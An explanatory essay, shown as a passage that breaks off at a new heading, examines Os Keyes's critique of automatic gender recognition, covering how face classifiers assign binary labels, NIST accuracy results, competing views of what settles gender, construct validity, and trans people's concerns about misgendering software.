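# Keyes's critique of automatic gender recognition and the problem of measuring gender with machine learning

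## How software assigns a gender, and what its answers are checked against

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) is software that assigns a gender category to a person from data such as a photograph, a voice recording or a name. Most research on it concerns faces, and companies have sold it as part of their face-analysis services. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Os Keyes (2018) argued that researchers build it on an idea of gender that leaves out transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Assessing that criticism requires some knowledge of what such a system computes and what its makers check its results against when they call it accurate.

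### From a photograph to an answer

Developers start with a large set of face photographs, each with a label that is nearly always "male" or "female". Someone produced each label by asking the person, copying it from a document, or judging from the picture. The label looks the same in the file whichever method was used.

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, divide the processing of a face into four steps. The software first finds the face in the image and crops it. Second, it resizes and aligns the crop, evens out brightness and contrast, and removes the neck and background. Third, it turns the face into numerical features. Older systems use distances between landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, or statistics of skin texture, while a neural network produces a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Quaresmini and Zanotti add that it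 is unclear from the literature which features carry the information about gender. Hairstyle seems to matter a lot, even in systems that are supposed to analyse only the face.

The fourth step is classification. In a typical neural network the last layer yields one raw score per category, here z_F for female and z_M for male, and a standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

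p(female) = exp(z_F) / (exp(z_F) + exp(z_M))

p(male) = exp(z_M) / (exp(z_F) + exp(z_M))

The two probabilities sum to one for any photograph, so the network cannot assign any probability to "neither", "both" or "cannot be determined from a picture". During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the labelled category receives a high probability across the training photographs. In use, the software applies a threshold, commonly 0.5, to the probability to choose one of the two categories.

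Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. Scores of 10.6 for female and 6.0 for male give p(female) = 0.99, and so do scores of −6.0 and −10.6. If low scores on both sides meant that a face resembled neither group of training photographs, the formula would discard that information. A confidence of 0.99 therefore means that one option scored much higher than the other. If the system is well calibrated, it also means that about 99 in 100 answers with that confidence match the label. It doesn't measure whether the label was right or whether the two categories fit the person, so it can be 0.99 even for someone who fits neither.

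Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a sample of such output for its image service, Rekognition. For a single face, AWS's *detect-faces* lists the position of the face in the image, the coordinates of the eyes, nose and jaw, an age range of 32 to 48, a beard, and the gender "Male" with a confidence of 99.57 per cent. The prediction from a face has only two possible values. Rekognition also has a field for the known gender of celebrities, which stores recorded information about a named person and can be Male, Female, Nonbinary or Unlisted. *Gender Recognition Technology* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2021) describes the same restriction to two predicted values across existing systems for faces and voices.

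ITIF (2019), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, complained that an audit of facial analysis had overstated the problem by ignoring confidence scores, which customers can use to discard uncertain answers. This is fair for faces near the threshold, but it does not help when the software gives a high-confidence answer in a category that does not fit the person.

Raising the threshold for classifying someone as female excludes more men from that category, but also more women. Ngan and Grother (2015) measured this trade-off for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*. They ran nine algorithms from six organisations, most of them commercial, on 951,766 visa and police photographs. The test's interface specified a score between 0 (certainly male) and 1 (certainly female).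 On these results, to be 99 per cent sure that a person admitted as female was female, an operator would have to turn away 10 per cent of the women.

An operator can also set aside the scores in the middle as too uncertain to act on, and some software does not process every image. One algorithm, from the research organisation MITRE, failed on about 15 per cent of the photographs because it could not extract features from them. These outcomes reflect a weak signal or an unusable picture, not a third gender.

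Ngan and Grother scored the algorithms by comparing each answer with the label on the photograph. Male accuracy is the share of male-labelled images that the software classified as male, and female accuracy is the same measure for female-labelled images. The best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, matched the label 96.5 per cent of the time, and the weakest 88.1 per cent. Every algorithm had lower female accuracy than male accuracy, by between 1.8 and 12.5 percentage points.

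The results for young children show the effect of making software choose between male and female, with no option to answer "too young to tell". Ngan and Grother cite claims from anthropology that the skulls of boys and girls are very similar, which would leave the software little to go on. Four of the nine algorithms classified most boys aged ten and under as female. One of these, from the company Neurotechnology, labelled most children of either sex female, classifying 90 per cent of the girls as female and only 20 per cent of the boys as male.

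### From ninety faces to a commercial product

The basic design is more than thirty years old. Around 1990, Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski, in *SexNet*, shrank photographs to 30 by 30 pixels, used one neural network to compress each photograph to 40 numbers, and trained a second to turn those numbers into a 1 for a male face or a 0 for a female one. The error rate on a set of 90 faces was 8.1 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for human viewers. At about the same time, Cottrell and Metcalfe, in *EMPATH*, photographed ten female and ten male psychology students feigning different emotions. They trained networks to identify the person, the emotion and the gender, and the networks classified gender perfectly on the training images. The paper uses "gender" in its title but "sex" in its results, and the field has continued to use the two words interchangeably.

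The survey *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition (2012)* covers recognizing gender from a person's face, walk and body shape. For faces, the most common classifier was then the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. Companies were already selling gender recognition software. NEC, Germany's Cognitec and others entered software in the NIST test, whose final submissions closed in October 2013. Gender prediction later became a standard feature of general image services such as Amazon's, although in 2018 Keyes still described many applications as little more than prototypes.

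Ngan and Grother list proposed uses of the software. A digital sign could change its advertisement according to the gender of the person walking past, and a shop could count male and female visitors to plan its stock. Cameras could monitor areas restricted to one gender. Police or border agencies could speed up a face search by comparing a photograph only with database entries labelled with the same gender, and searching the whole database when the gender score is uncertain. Keyes adds the example of an alarm that sounds when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom or changing room.

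### Four different facts about a person

These uses can depend on different facts. A rule for a changing room might depend on a person's sex, the gender they say they have, or how they look to others, and people use the word "gender" for all three.

Sex assigned at birth is the category that someone, usually a doctor or midwife, recorded for a baby, generally based on visible anatomy. A person's anatomy, chromosomes and hormones do not always indicate the same sex. Intersex people have physical characteristics that do not fit the typical male or female pattern, and some find this out only at puberty or later. Self-declared gender is the gender a person says they have. It matches the sex assigned at birth for cisgender (cis) people but not for trans people. Non-binary people are neither simply men nor simply women.

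Gender expression is how a person presents themselves through clothes, hair, make-up and the like. Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that it is an unreliable guide to gender, because a man may wear make-up and a woman may cut her hair short and wear none. Perceived gender is what an observer concludes from all of this. It depends partly on the observer, so two people can reach different conclusions.

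People who disagree sharply about gender can accept these distinctions. They disagree about which of these facts makes someone a woman or a man, and each view implies its own reference standard, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores a system. Machine-learning researchers call this standard "ground truth".

### What settles a person's gender

On one view, people have the final say, or close to it, on what their own gender is. The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher gave this view its best-known form in 2009 and called it first-person authority. Woollard's *First-Person Authority over Gender* (2026) explains that Bettcher's claim is ethical. When someone says "I am a woman", other people have an obligation to accept it as part of respecting her as an autonomous agent. In the trans communities Bettcher describes, saying this is an act of self-identification, so "self-knowledge" describes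 the view only loosely.

Other philosophers argue for more than an obligation. Gus Turyn describes a woman, Dana, who politely uses "they" for a non-binary acquaintance while privately believing that the acquaintance is a man. Dana behaves correctly but still seems to do something wrong, so Turyn concludes that what people say about their gender must also be the best evidence others can have of it. Graham Bex-Priestley goes further, holding that a sincere claim about one's own gender is guaranteed to be true. Woollard defends all three kinds of authority but allows that a claim can be wrong, though outsiders almost never have the personal information they would need to know when one is.

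The versions differ on whether a self-declared label is something owed respect, the best available evidence, or the fact itself, but under all of them a researcher testing software has to ask the person. The usual objection is that most of society does not use the words "woman" and "man" this way. Bettcher agrees that it doesn't, and says the dominant practice ties gender to genitals. She rejects that practice as abusive and based on false beliefs about sex.

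Sociologists have instead studied gender in interactions between people. West and Zimmerman (1987), in *Doing Gender*, separate sex, which is based on agreed biological criteria, from sex category, which is how people classify one another in daily life. They define gender as the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what others expect of that category. People rarely check the biological criteria and instead apply what West and Zimmerman call an "if-can" test, placing someone in a category if the person can be seen as a member, unless there is evidence against it. West and Zimmerman take from Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna the example of a child who looks at a picture of a person in a suit and tie and says it is a man "because he has a pee-pee". The child has seen only the clothes and assumed the anatomy. Kessler and McKenna call this process gender attribution, and they regard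 "female" and "male" as its products.

The reference standard that suits this view is perceived gender, the judgement of observers. Much face data is labelled this way in practice, but the practice is hard to defend by citing West and Zimmerman. They deny that gender is a trait or a variable, and they criticise the survey researcher who fills in a respondent's gender from the sound of a voice on the telephone. They describe attribution as happening in a situation, between people who respond to one another and can change their minds. An annotator who labels cropped photographs records only a judgement, without the situation, the interaction or any later change of mind.

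The third view is that biological sex determines whether someone is a man or a woman. The philosopher Alex Byrne defends it in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020). He argues that dictionaries define "woman" as "adult human female", and that one would expect English to have a word for the adult females of our own species, for which "woman" is the only candidate. He also imagines societies in which the sexes have swapped roles. The females there still seem to be women, which counts against defining gender by social position. The view has to account for intersex people and for cases where the criteria for sex conflict. A defender of Bettcher would reply that a dictionary records the dominant practice but cannot show that it should be the only one.

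If Byrne is right, a study should check its software against sex. In practice that means the sex recorded at birth, since few researchers will test chromosomes and many countries let people change the sex on their passports. AGR also looks least paradoxical on this view. Bone structure and facial hair correlate with sex, so the software would be estimating a hidden fact from visible signs, with errors, much as a doctor estimates age from an X-ray.

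The standards part company in cases like these invented ones:

| Person | Self-declared gender | Perceived gender | Sex assigned at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cis woman with long hair | woman | woman | female |
| Cis woman of 75 whom strangers call "sir" | woman | man | female |
| Trans man with a beard | man | man | female |
| Non-binary person whom strangers take for a woman | non-binary | woman | male |

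If a system labels the bearded trans man "male", the label is right by two standards and wrong by the third. For the last person, none of the labels the system can give matches their self-declared gender.

Such cases have little effect on overall accuracy. If two standards disagree about one person in a hundred, switching between them changes the total by at most one percentage point. A result like NEC's 96.5 per cent is therefore compatible with all three views, and it does not show how well the software classifies the people about whom they differ. Those people have to be tested separately. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite one such test, in which commercial services did markedly worse on trans people. The source of the labels can matter even in the oldest experiments. Human viewers had an error rate of 11.6 per cent on the *SexNet* faces, which was possible only because the labels came from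 something other than those viewers' own judgement.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' long-standing vocabulary for this kind of problem into the study of fair computing. Many things researchers want to measure, such as socioeconomic status, are constructs, which are abstractions that no instrument can read directly. Researchers infer a construct from something observable, and the rule that connects the two is called the operationalisation. Examples include using income to stand for socioeconomic status and using the category an annotator chose after looking at a face to stand for gender.

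Any such measure can be assessed for reliability and construct validity. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar results, for instance when somebody repeats the measurement a week later. Construct validity is whether the results capture the intended idea. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, including whether the operationalisation covers the whole construct, whether the results agree with other sound measures of it, and what follows when people act on the results.

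Height makes a simple illustration. Write each measurement as the true height plus an error:

measurement = h + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. The errors on dating websites don't average out, because men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles therefore doesn't bring the mean closer to the true height. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes random error as a failure of reliability and systematic error as a failure of validity.

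A measure can thus be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American health care software that selects patients for programmes meant to give extra help to those with the greatest needs. Many of these models use a patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Costs are easy to record, and adding up the same bills twice gives the same total. But patients who have trouble getting care run up smaller bills than equally sick patients who get it easily. One such model measured spending rather than need. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

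The NIST results contain both random and systematic errors. When the software received four photographs of the same person instead of one, misclassification fell by as much as half, as one would expect of random error. But NEC's best algorithm matched the label for 97 per cent of women in their twenties and only 82.5 per cent of women in their eighties, and it is not clear that more photographs of each woman would reduce that difference. More photographs also cannot show whether the label recorded the right fact about a person.

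Agreement between classifiers or annotators is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is a tool that predicts reoffending from arrest records. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two gender classifiers trained on observers' labels may agree on almost every face, as may five annotators, even if nobody asked the people in the pictures what their gender is.

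How much this matters depends on the use. To narrow a face search, the software only needs to put two photographs of the same person in the same half of the database. Reliability is nearly enough for this, since the software could label every man female without harming the search. When software controls entry to a changing room, its answer also has to match whatever fact the rule is about.

Gender is a contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several competing ways. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of such a construct they are operationalising. AWS partly does this in *Gender*, a page of documentation for Rekognition. It describes the prediction as binary and based on the physical appearance of a face in a particular image, and warns that the prediction does not categorise gender identity. For example, a male actor in a long wig and earrings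 might be predicted to be female. AWS advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and recommends it for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users on a social media platform.

That recommendation brings back the problem the warning was meant to avoid. The share of users whose pictures the software classifies as female matches the share who are women only if the errors in each direction cancel. The weakest algorithm in the NIST test matched the label for 81.9 per cent of women and 94.4 per cent of men. On a platform with 1,000 of each, it would count 819 of the women and 56 of the men as female and report a female share of just under 44 per cent.

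## Keyes's 2018 study of how researchers define gender

Keyes examined how the people who build and use AGR understand gender a year before Jacobs and Wallach asked researchers to define the contested ideas they measure. Keyes was then a first-year doctoral student at the University of Washington, working in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. HCI researchers had recently begun to run AGR on profile pictures to compare how men and women behave online. *The Misgendering Machines* therefore covers both the software's developers and the researchers who use it.

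Keyes compared papers from both groups with what they call the traditional view of gender, a set of everyday Western beliefs that sociologists such as Kessler and McKenna had described. In this view, gender is binary (everyone is either a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can move from one category to the other), and physiological (the body determines the category). Keyes calls a view of gender trans-inclusive if it drops all three beliefs. Keyes, who is trans, warns readers not to take the paper as "the trans view" of the technology, because trans people hold many ideas about gender.

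### Coding 58 papers

As an outsider to pattern recognition, Keyes chose seven of the field's journals and conferences by H-index, a measure of citations. (A journal has an H-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each.) Keyes hoped that heavily cited venues would contain the papers that set the field's norms. Keyes went through each venue's whole archive, picked out papers by reading the abstracts, and found 58 from 1995 to 2017. All but six appeared in the last ten years of that period, and 33 came from two journals, *Pattern Recognition* and *Pattern Recognition Letters*.

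Keyes then read each paper and recorded whether its authors relied on each part of the traditional view, either openly or by implication. Judging from the percentages, 28 of the papers were about gender recognition. The other 30 used it as a test case for a more general technique, such as a new way of representing faces.

| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender (28) | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
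| No gender focus (30) | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All (58) | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

Some passages were easy to code. One group of authors replaced the facial expression labels in an existing set of face photographs with "male/female" and mentioned no other possibility, which Keyes coded as binary. Some authors wrote that their network responded most to the centre of the mouth and the area around the eyes, or that they aimed to capture sexual differences in the shape of faces. Keyes coded these statements as physiological.

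It was harder to tell whether a paper treated gender as immutable. One team wrote of a picture tagged "female" that "we suspect it is a man in a wig". Keyes points out that the team did not consider that the person might be trans, and concludes that the team assumed gender cannot change. Another team listed gender, age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes takes to mean traits that a person cannot change.

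The binary figure is the most reliable of the three, because software with only two possible answers treats gender as binary whatever its designers believe, even if the paper never discusses the matter. A paper that does not discuss whether gender can change provides no such evidence, and Keyes reports that many did not discuss it. The 72.4 per cent therefore depends on what Keyes inferred from brief remarks. The comment about the wig shows that the team let the apparent sex of the body override everything else in the picture, but they may have had no view on whether a person can change gender.

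Keyes found that authors without a special interest in gender mostly didn't say what distinguishes men from women, so the gap in the physiological column doesn't necessarily mean that they had a more open idea of gender. Some instead tied gender to other aspects of appearance, for example by noting that a person with a goatee is more likely to be male and less likely to wear lipstick.

Content analyses often have a second reader code the same texts independently, and the two readers' rate of agreement shows how reliable the coding is. Keyes reports no second coder. This hardly matters for the binary column, but another reader might well have reached a different total for immutability. A smaller problem is that the clearest statement Keyes quotes, that gender classification is a "binary classification problem", comes from a 2013 multimedia symposium that is not one of the seven venues.

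Another limitation is that selecting venues by citation rank may have missed influential papers in specialist outlets. Keyes accepts this but thinks the results are too uniform for such papers to change the overall finding. But uniform results within seven mainstream venues are weak evidence about the venues left out. Keyes later cites two attempts to include trans people in the data, both published in security and forensics outlets outside the sample. One concerned recognising faces before and after gender transition, so its authors could hardly have assumed that gender never changes.

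A larger limit is that Keyes coded papers without running any software, so the table shows how researchers defined gender but not how often their systems misclassify trans people. Keyes called for an audit to measure this.

### How HCI researchers checked the software

The second sample consists of 12 HCI papers from four conferences, all from 2014 or later. Nearly all of them studied behaviour on social networks, and most used commercial software. For this sample, Keyes also looked at how the authors discussed AGR. None of them mentioned trans people, described the software's model of gender or listed that model among the study's limitations. None explicitly defined gender themselves. In one paper the authors wrote that race was "limited to" three categories but made no such remark about the two genders, which Keyes takes as a sign that they saw nothing missing from the gender categories.

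In a 2017 study of inequality on Twitter, Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto argued that the software was reliable, reporting that its average confidence in its gender labels was 95.22 per cent, plus or minus 0.015. Keyes replies that this tests only whether the results are consistent with the software's own definition of gender, not whether that definition fits the users. The small margin of error doesn't answer this objection, because it describes how precisely the team knew the average score and would shrink as they added users even if half of the labels were wrong.

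Keyes found one attempt to compare the software with what users said about themselves. An and Weber (2016), in *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees*, studied which hashtags different groups of New Yorkers used on Twitter. They ran the profile pictures of 767,300 active users through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, which found a face in 49 per cent of them. To check the gender labels, they searched users' descriptions of themselves for words such as "wife", "mother" and "girl", or "husband", "dad" and "guy". The Face++ label matched the description for 82 per cent of 2,433 women and 86 per cent of 2,033 men.

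Keyes observes that even within a binary scheme, the software contradicted 18 per cent of women and 14 per cent of men. Some of these disagreements may not be software errors. A mother may use a photograph of her son, and a keyword search would count a man as a woman if he writes that he loves his wife. An and Weber acknowledge a similar problem with their check on age, which counted a teacher's "11yr" of experience as an age.

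The check also covered only 4,466 users, about 1 per cent of those with a detectable face. All of them had described themselves with a plainly gendered word, so the check would have excluded anyone who wrote "non-binary" and none of the keywords.

An and Weber defend their labels as "noisy-at-individual but stable-in-aggregate". Their own figures allow a test of this. Face++ classified 51.6 per cent of the users as male. Suppose that the rates from the keyword check hold for everyone, and let m be the true share of men. The software then labels as male 86 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women:

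0.86m + 0.18(1 − m) = 0.516

This gives m = 0.494, so the slight male majority becomes a slight female one. A total can come out the same on a second run and still be off by enough to change a finding.

The check was later given more weight than it deserved. Reis, Kwak, An and colleagues (2017), in *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere*, cited the hashtag study as showing that Face++ gives accurate information on gender and race, although the study had no check on race. They also used a similar method. Jisun An co-wrote both papers.

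*Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) inferred gender from usernames and tested its classifier on Twitter users who had stated their gender in a survey. Their answers were a sounder reference standard than keywords. The classifier correctly identified 83.2 per cent of the women and 83.5 per cent of the men. Of the accounts it labelled as women's, 90.9 per cent belonged to women, but only 71.4 per cent of those it labelled as men's belonged to men. These figures imply that the test group had about two women for every man, so similar error rates produced a larger share of mistakes among the accounts labelled as men's. The classifier still had only two outputs, so it would have been wrong about anyone who gave a different answer.

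### Why Keyes says that software can only assign gender

Keyes also draws a conclusion that no count of papers could establish, which is that AGR cannot recognise gender at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person knows about their own gender takes priority over what other people assign to them.
2. AGR derives a gender from outward signs such as the face, without asking the person.
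3. AGR therefore assigns gender and does not recognise it.
4. A system that respected trans people would have to give priority to their self-knowledge, which AGR by design does not do. A trans-inclusive version is thus "a contradiction in terms".

Keyes supports the self-knowledge premise by pointing to trans people. To be trans is to have a gender other than the one society assumed, so if outside assignment determined gender, nobody could be trans. For readers who already accept that trans women are women and trans men are men, this is a good reason to reject outside assignment as the test of gender. It will not persuade someone who thinks, as Byrne does, that sex determines who is a woman or a man, because that person rejects the starting point.

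There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion that AGR only assigns gender. People have special authority over whether they are in pain, yet a nurse can often tell from a patient's face. Having the final say about something does not prevent others from inferring it. Keyes seems to fill the gap with two arguments, one about reliability and one about consent, which support different conclusions.

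In one passage Keyes writes that recognising gender would be "impossible to reliably do by inference". A trans man photographed before and after growing a beard is a man in both pictures, but the software may change its answer because it responds to the beard. When it classifies him correctly, that is because his appearance happens to match what it learned about men. This is a serious weakness, but it is a matter of degree, since the inference usually works for a cis man with a beard, much as the nurse's does. The point about reliability supports the claim that AGR cannot be trusted with people whose looks and gender diverge from the common pattern, but it doesn't show that no system has ever recognised anybody's gender.

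Elsewhere Keyes objects to "non-consensually defining" someone's gender. This objection applies even to accurate software, because using it to classify people at a gate would still take away a decision that belongs to them. The objection is close to Bettcher's ethical version of first-person authority, and it makes a trans-inclusive AGR system a contradiction. But it permits a system that asks people first. It also seems to condemn ordinary behavior, since everyone assigns genders to strangers at a glance. A defender of Keyes needs to explain why this is worse when done with software.

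### Harms, and what trans people told interviewers

Keyes's claims about harm mostly don't depend on this argument. Keyes considers the most dangerous use to be an alarm at the door of a bathroom or changing room. Some AGR papers propose that it alert an "operator", but they don't specify what happens next. Keyes suggests that the operator might send the person to the other room, call the police, or demand identity papers, which are hard to change in many places. People already call the police on trans people in bathrooms, and Keyes expects the alarms to make this more frequent, with the worst consequences for trans feminine people of colour.

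Misgendering can do harm without any confrontation. One paper describes a billboard that advertises cars when it detects a man and dresses when it detects a woman. A trans man who sees it switch to dresses as he approaches learns that the system has classified him as a woman. Keyes cites psychological research that links repeated misgendering by people to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma.

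Keyes uses "erasure" to mean that a technology can spread the assumption that trans people do not exist. An architect who plans to install AGR has to divide visitors into men and women, and has less reason to include a room that anyone can use. A social media researcher who relies on AGR cannot study non-binary users, because none appear in the data.

These were predictions, made when few such systems were in use. They also assume that the software misclassifies trans people more often than others. Software with only two labels must misclassify non-binary people, but whether it misclassifies trans men and women more often has to be tested, and Keyes had only researchers' definitions of gender as evidence. A cis woman whom strangers take for a man would also set off the alarm at the door, so the danger isn't confined to trans people.

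Earlier in 2018, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham had interviewed 13 trans people about automatic gender recognition for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*. The telephone interviews lasted about 85 minutes on average. Three of the interviewees worked in technology, and seven described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer or bigender. The interviewers presented possible uses in marketing, security and robotics, chosen to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and asked interviewees how they would feel if the software got their gender right or wrong.

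All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people the software would classify. Five rejected the idea that outward features reveal gender, because they saw gender as internal. Others had more practical doubts, because make-up, hormones and surgery change how a person looks and not everyone can get them. Many feared surveillance, and one of the technologists worried that hostile officials could use the software to find and track trans people.

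The interviewees disagreed about whether being misgendered by software is worse than being misgendered by a person. Seven thought it was worse, three thought it was about the same and three thought it was better. Some of the seven said they could correct a person but not a machine. Others said being misgendered by a computer would hurt more because people think of computers as objective, and one described it as "a more precise mathematical analysis of me". Those who thought it was better tended to blame the technology, including one technologist who would conclude that "this machine is stupid".

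Software might be worse than a stranger's glance partly because it is harder to correct. A person who guesses wrong can apologise and change their mind, while a gate or a billboard can't respond to an objection. It is unclear how widely trans people share these views, since the interviewees were 13 volunteers responding to imagined situations rather than to software they had used. There was no comparison group of cis people.

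Hamidi and colleagues also drew a milder conclusion than Keyes did later that year. They recommended that designers leave gender out where they do not need it, tell people when a system will gender them, let people opt out, and let them describe their own gender and change that description later. They said they were not necessarily calling for gender recognition to be eliminated.

### Three objections

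A developer might answer Keyes that the software was only meant to estimate perceived gender, not to reveal anyone's inner sense of gender. This is a coherent aim, and it may be the right one for some research. In a study of whether Twitter users who look like women attract fewer followers, the relevant gender is the one other users see in the profile picture.

Keyes does not discuss this defence directly, but the findings suggest that it does little for the studies Keyes read, since none of the 12 HCI papers stated that it was measuring perceived gender. The defence can work, but researchers would have to say that they are measuring perceived gender, test the software against several observers and report how often those observers disagree. They would also have to limit their conclusions to people whom others see as women and men, rather than women and men in general. Keyes notes that social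 media researchers usually look for social differences between genders while the software looks for physical ones, and that the two do not match for some people, including trans people.

Another possible defence is that the software detects sex. Keyes would answer that sex is not strictly binary either, as intersex people show. In practice, the software also analyses only a person's appearance, and hormone therapy alters the face. According to Hamidi and colleagues, some biometrics researchers have described hormone therapy as a possible means of "biometric obfuscation", or disguise. Suppose that a changing room admits only people whose recorded sex at birth is female. The software might let in a trans woman who has taken hormones for years and stop a cis woman with a square jaw, breaking the rule in the very cases its supporters care about. This defence also gives no reason for an advertiser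 or a researcher studying hashtags to want to know anyone's sex.

Keyes addresses one objection, that trans people are a small part of the population and every algorithm makes some errors. Keyes replies that errors that fall mainly on one group amount to discrimination, and that trans people already run into systems designed without them almost everywhere.

Software with the same accuracy can affect people differently depending on how its errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 women use a changing room every day and the software wrongly stops ten of them each day, making it 99 per cent accurate for women. If the errors are random, it stops each woman about once in a hundred days, which is a nuisance. If the errors depend on appearance, it may stop the same ten women every day, and in practice they can no longer use the room.

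The reply is convincing for any use that affects individuals. It is less convincing against a study that publishes only totals and takes no action towards anyone in the data, although the corrected Twitter figure shows that totals can mislead too. It is also not an argument against AGR as such, since a developer could respond by trying to spread the errors more evenly. Keyes anticipates this response and argues that adding trans people to the training data leaves the software with a fixed list of categories and the assumption that gender shows in the body. Even if a developer could solve those problems, the software would still assign gender from outside. This last objection again depends on the self-knowledge premise.

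### Without the self-knowledge premise

A reader who rejects that premise will not accept that recognising gender is impossible or that a trans-inclusive system is a contradiction. Someone who thinks gender lies in how people classify one another won't see it as a flaw that software assigns gender, because on that view everyone gets their gender by being assigned one. If a reader thinks sex determines gender, they will see the software's output as an estimate that can be more or less accurate.

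Such a reader can still accept much of the paper. The papers in the HCI sample did not define what they were measuring, which is a fault on any view of gender. A high confidence score does not validate a label, whatever the label is supposed to record. Software that triggers a call to the police based on a face is dangerous to anyone whose face it misreads. These are criticisms of construct validity and of particular uses.

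Accepting Keyes's principle changes how a reader judges uses that harm nobody. Narrowing a police face search, for instance, requires little more than consistent labels. Under Keyes's principle this use is wrong like the rest, because the software still assigns a gender without consent. A reader who considers only validity and harm would probably allow it, and would judge other uses case by case.

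*Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* (2022) also rejects fixed gender categories, but without giving self-knowledge any special role. It treats identity as a set of constantly changing relations. On this view, a model built on fixed categories is inaccurate from the start, and once it is in use, its errors influence how people think about identity. This view also raises a problem for self-declared labels, because an answer given five years ago may no longer hold. That is a reason to let people update their answers, as Hamidi and colleagues recommend.

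### What Keyes recommends

Keyes tells designers not to build or deploy AGR, and to ask two questions instead. The first is whether their design needs to involve gender at all. A building might have bathrooms for everyone, for example. The second is whether gender is the information they want. An advertiser who uses gender to guess what people will buy could look at their interests instead, as some advertisers had already begun to do. This advice is useful even to readers who reject the rest of the argument, since it is usually better to measure something directly than to measure a proxy for it.

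Keyes recommends that researchers who need to know people's gender ask them to describe it in their own words, or use what those people have already disclosed. Researchers should also define the term in each paper. Keyes wants the HCI community to offer tutorials, guidelines for reviewers and other teaching materials, because few computing researchers have been trained in the subject.

For large studies of social media, where asking everyone is impractical, Keyes suggests looking for pronouns in profiles, informal terms such as "enby" (for non-binary) and hashtags that trans people use, such as #GirlsLikeUs. This is in tension with the argument against inferring gender, because someone who posts a hashtag, unlike someone who lists their pronouns, may only be showing support. The method is a more careful version of An and Weber's keyword search and could produce some of the same errors. It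 would also produce lists of people who are probably trans, which some of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees feared. Asking for consent avoids both problems but yields a smaller sample.

### When a machine's answer passes for truth

Keyes later returned to the fear some interviewees had of being judged by an "objective" computer. In *Truth from the Machine*, Keyes, Hitzig and Blell (2021) examined scientific projects that use AI to detect autism and homosexuality. They argue that worries about discrimination and bad science should be considered together here, because if the public regards AI as a source of scientific truth, a classifier can make a harmful idea about identity look like a discovery. They criticise, among other work, an attempt to detect homosexuality from faces. The researchers later said they had wanted to demonstrate the danger of such technology, and Keyes and colleagues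 ask why that required detailed instructions for building it.

The case studies do not include gender recognition, but the same reasoning applies to it. A label of "male, 99.57 per cent" looks like a measurement, so someone who sees it may conclude that a camera can measure gender, when the software's designers only assumed this.

Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, consider why such answers are hard to dispute. They discuss a 1998 book by the philosopher Alison Adam, who had studied Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of common sense. Cyc's engineers tagged some statements as "knowledge" and others as mere "belief", and they usually tagged the views of minorities as belief. People who saw the world differently had little way to contest the tags. Keyes and Creel argue that machine learning has a similar effect today. People are less likely to challenge an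 algorithm's decision than a human's, because their culture portrays algorithms as better judges that can find truths people miss.

The 2018 interviews fit this account only partly. Some interviewees expected a machine's judgement to carry extra weight, but others said they would dismiss it as a design flaw. Keyes and Creel would like more people to be able to dismiss it in this way. They favour systems that pause at critical moments so that a person can decide, partly because people who watch an algorithm make mistakes learn when not to trust it. They cite research in which such involvement lowered people's trust, which they consider a good outcome when that trust was too high.

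They also warn against treating better representation as a cure. They write that technology companies have used complaints about bias in facial recognition as a reason to collect the faces of more kinds of people. They propose ways to spread control as well as data. One is federated learning, in which people's data stays on their own devices and the central model receives only limited updates. In one version, users can also set their own learning goals. Another is to train several models on different data or with different categories and show where the models disagree, instead of merging them into one answer.

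This position is more constructive than Keyes's 2018 advice to avoid AGR altogether, although Keyes and Creel do not apply it to gender. If several models disagreed about a face, that would at least show that no single answer was obvious. But the models would still infer gender from appearance, and the system would meet Keyes's original objection only if it also asked the person in the photograph.

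## Fairness research built on observers' labels: Gender Shades and CelebA

Keyes advises designers to leave gender out wherever they can. Researchers who test whether software treats women worse than men cannot follow that advice, because they have to record who is a woman and who is a man. In these studies, gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic by which researchers group people to compare how they are treated.

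Observers assigned the gender labels in two well-known sets of photographs used in fairness research. In *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial AGR, gender is both what the software predicts and one of the characteristics by which the study groups the software's errors. Research with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, usually uses gender only to group errors.

### 1,270 members of parliament

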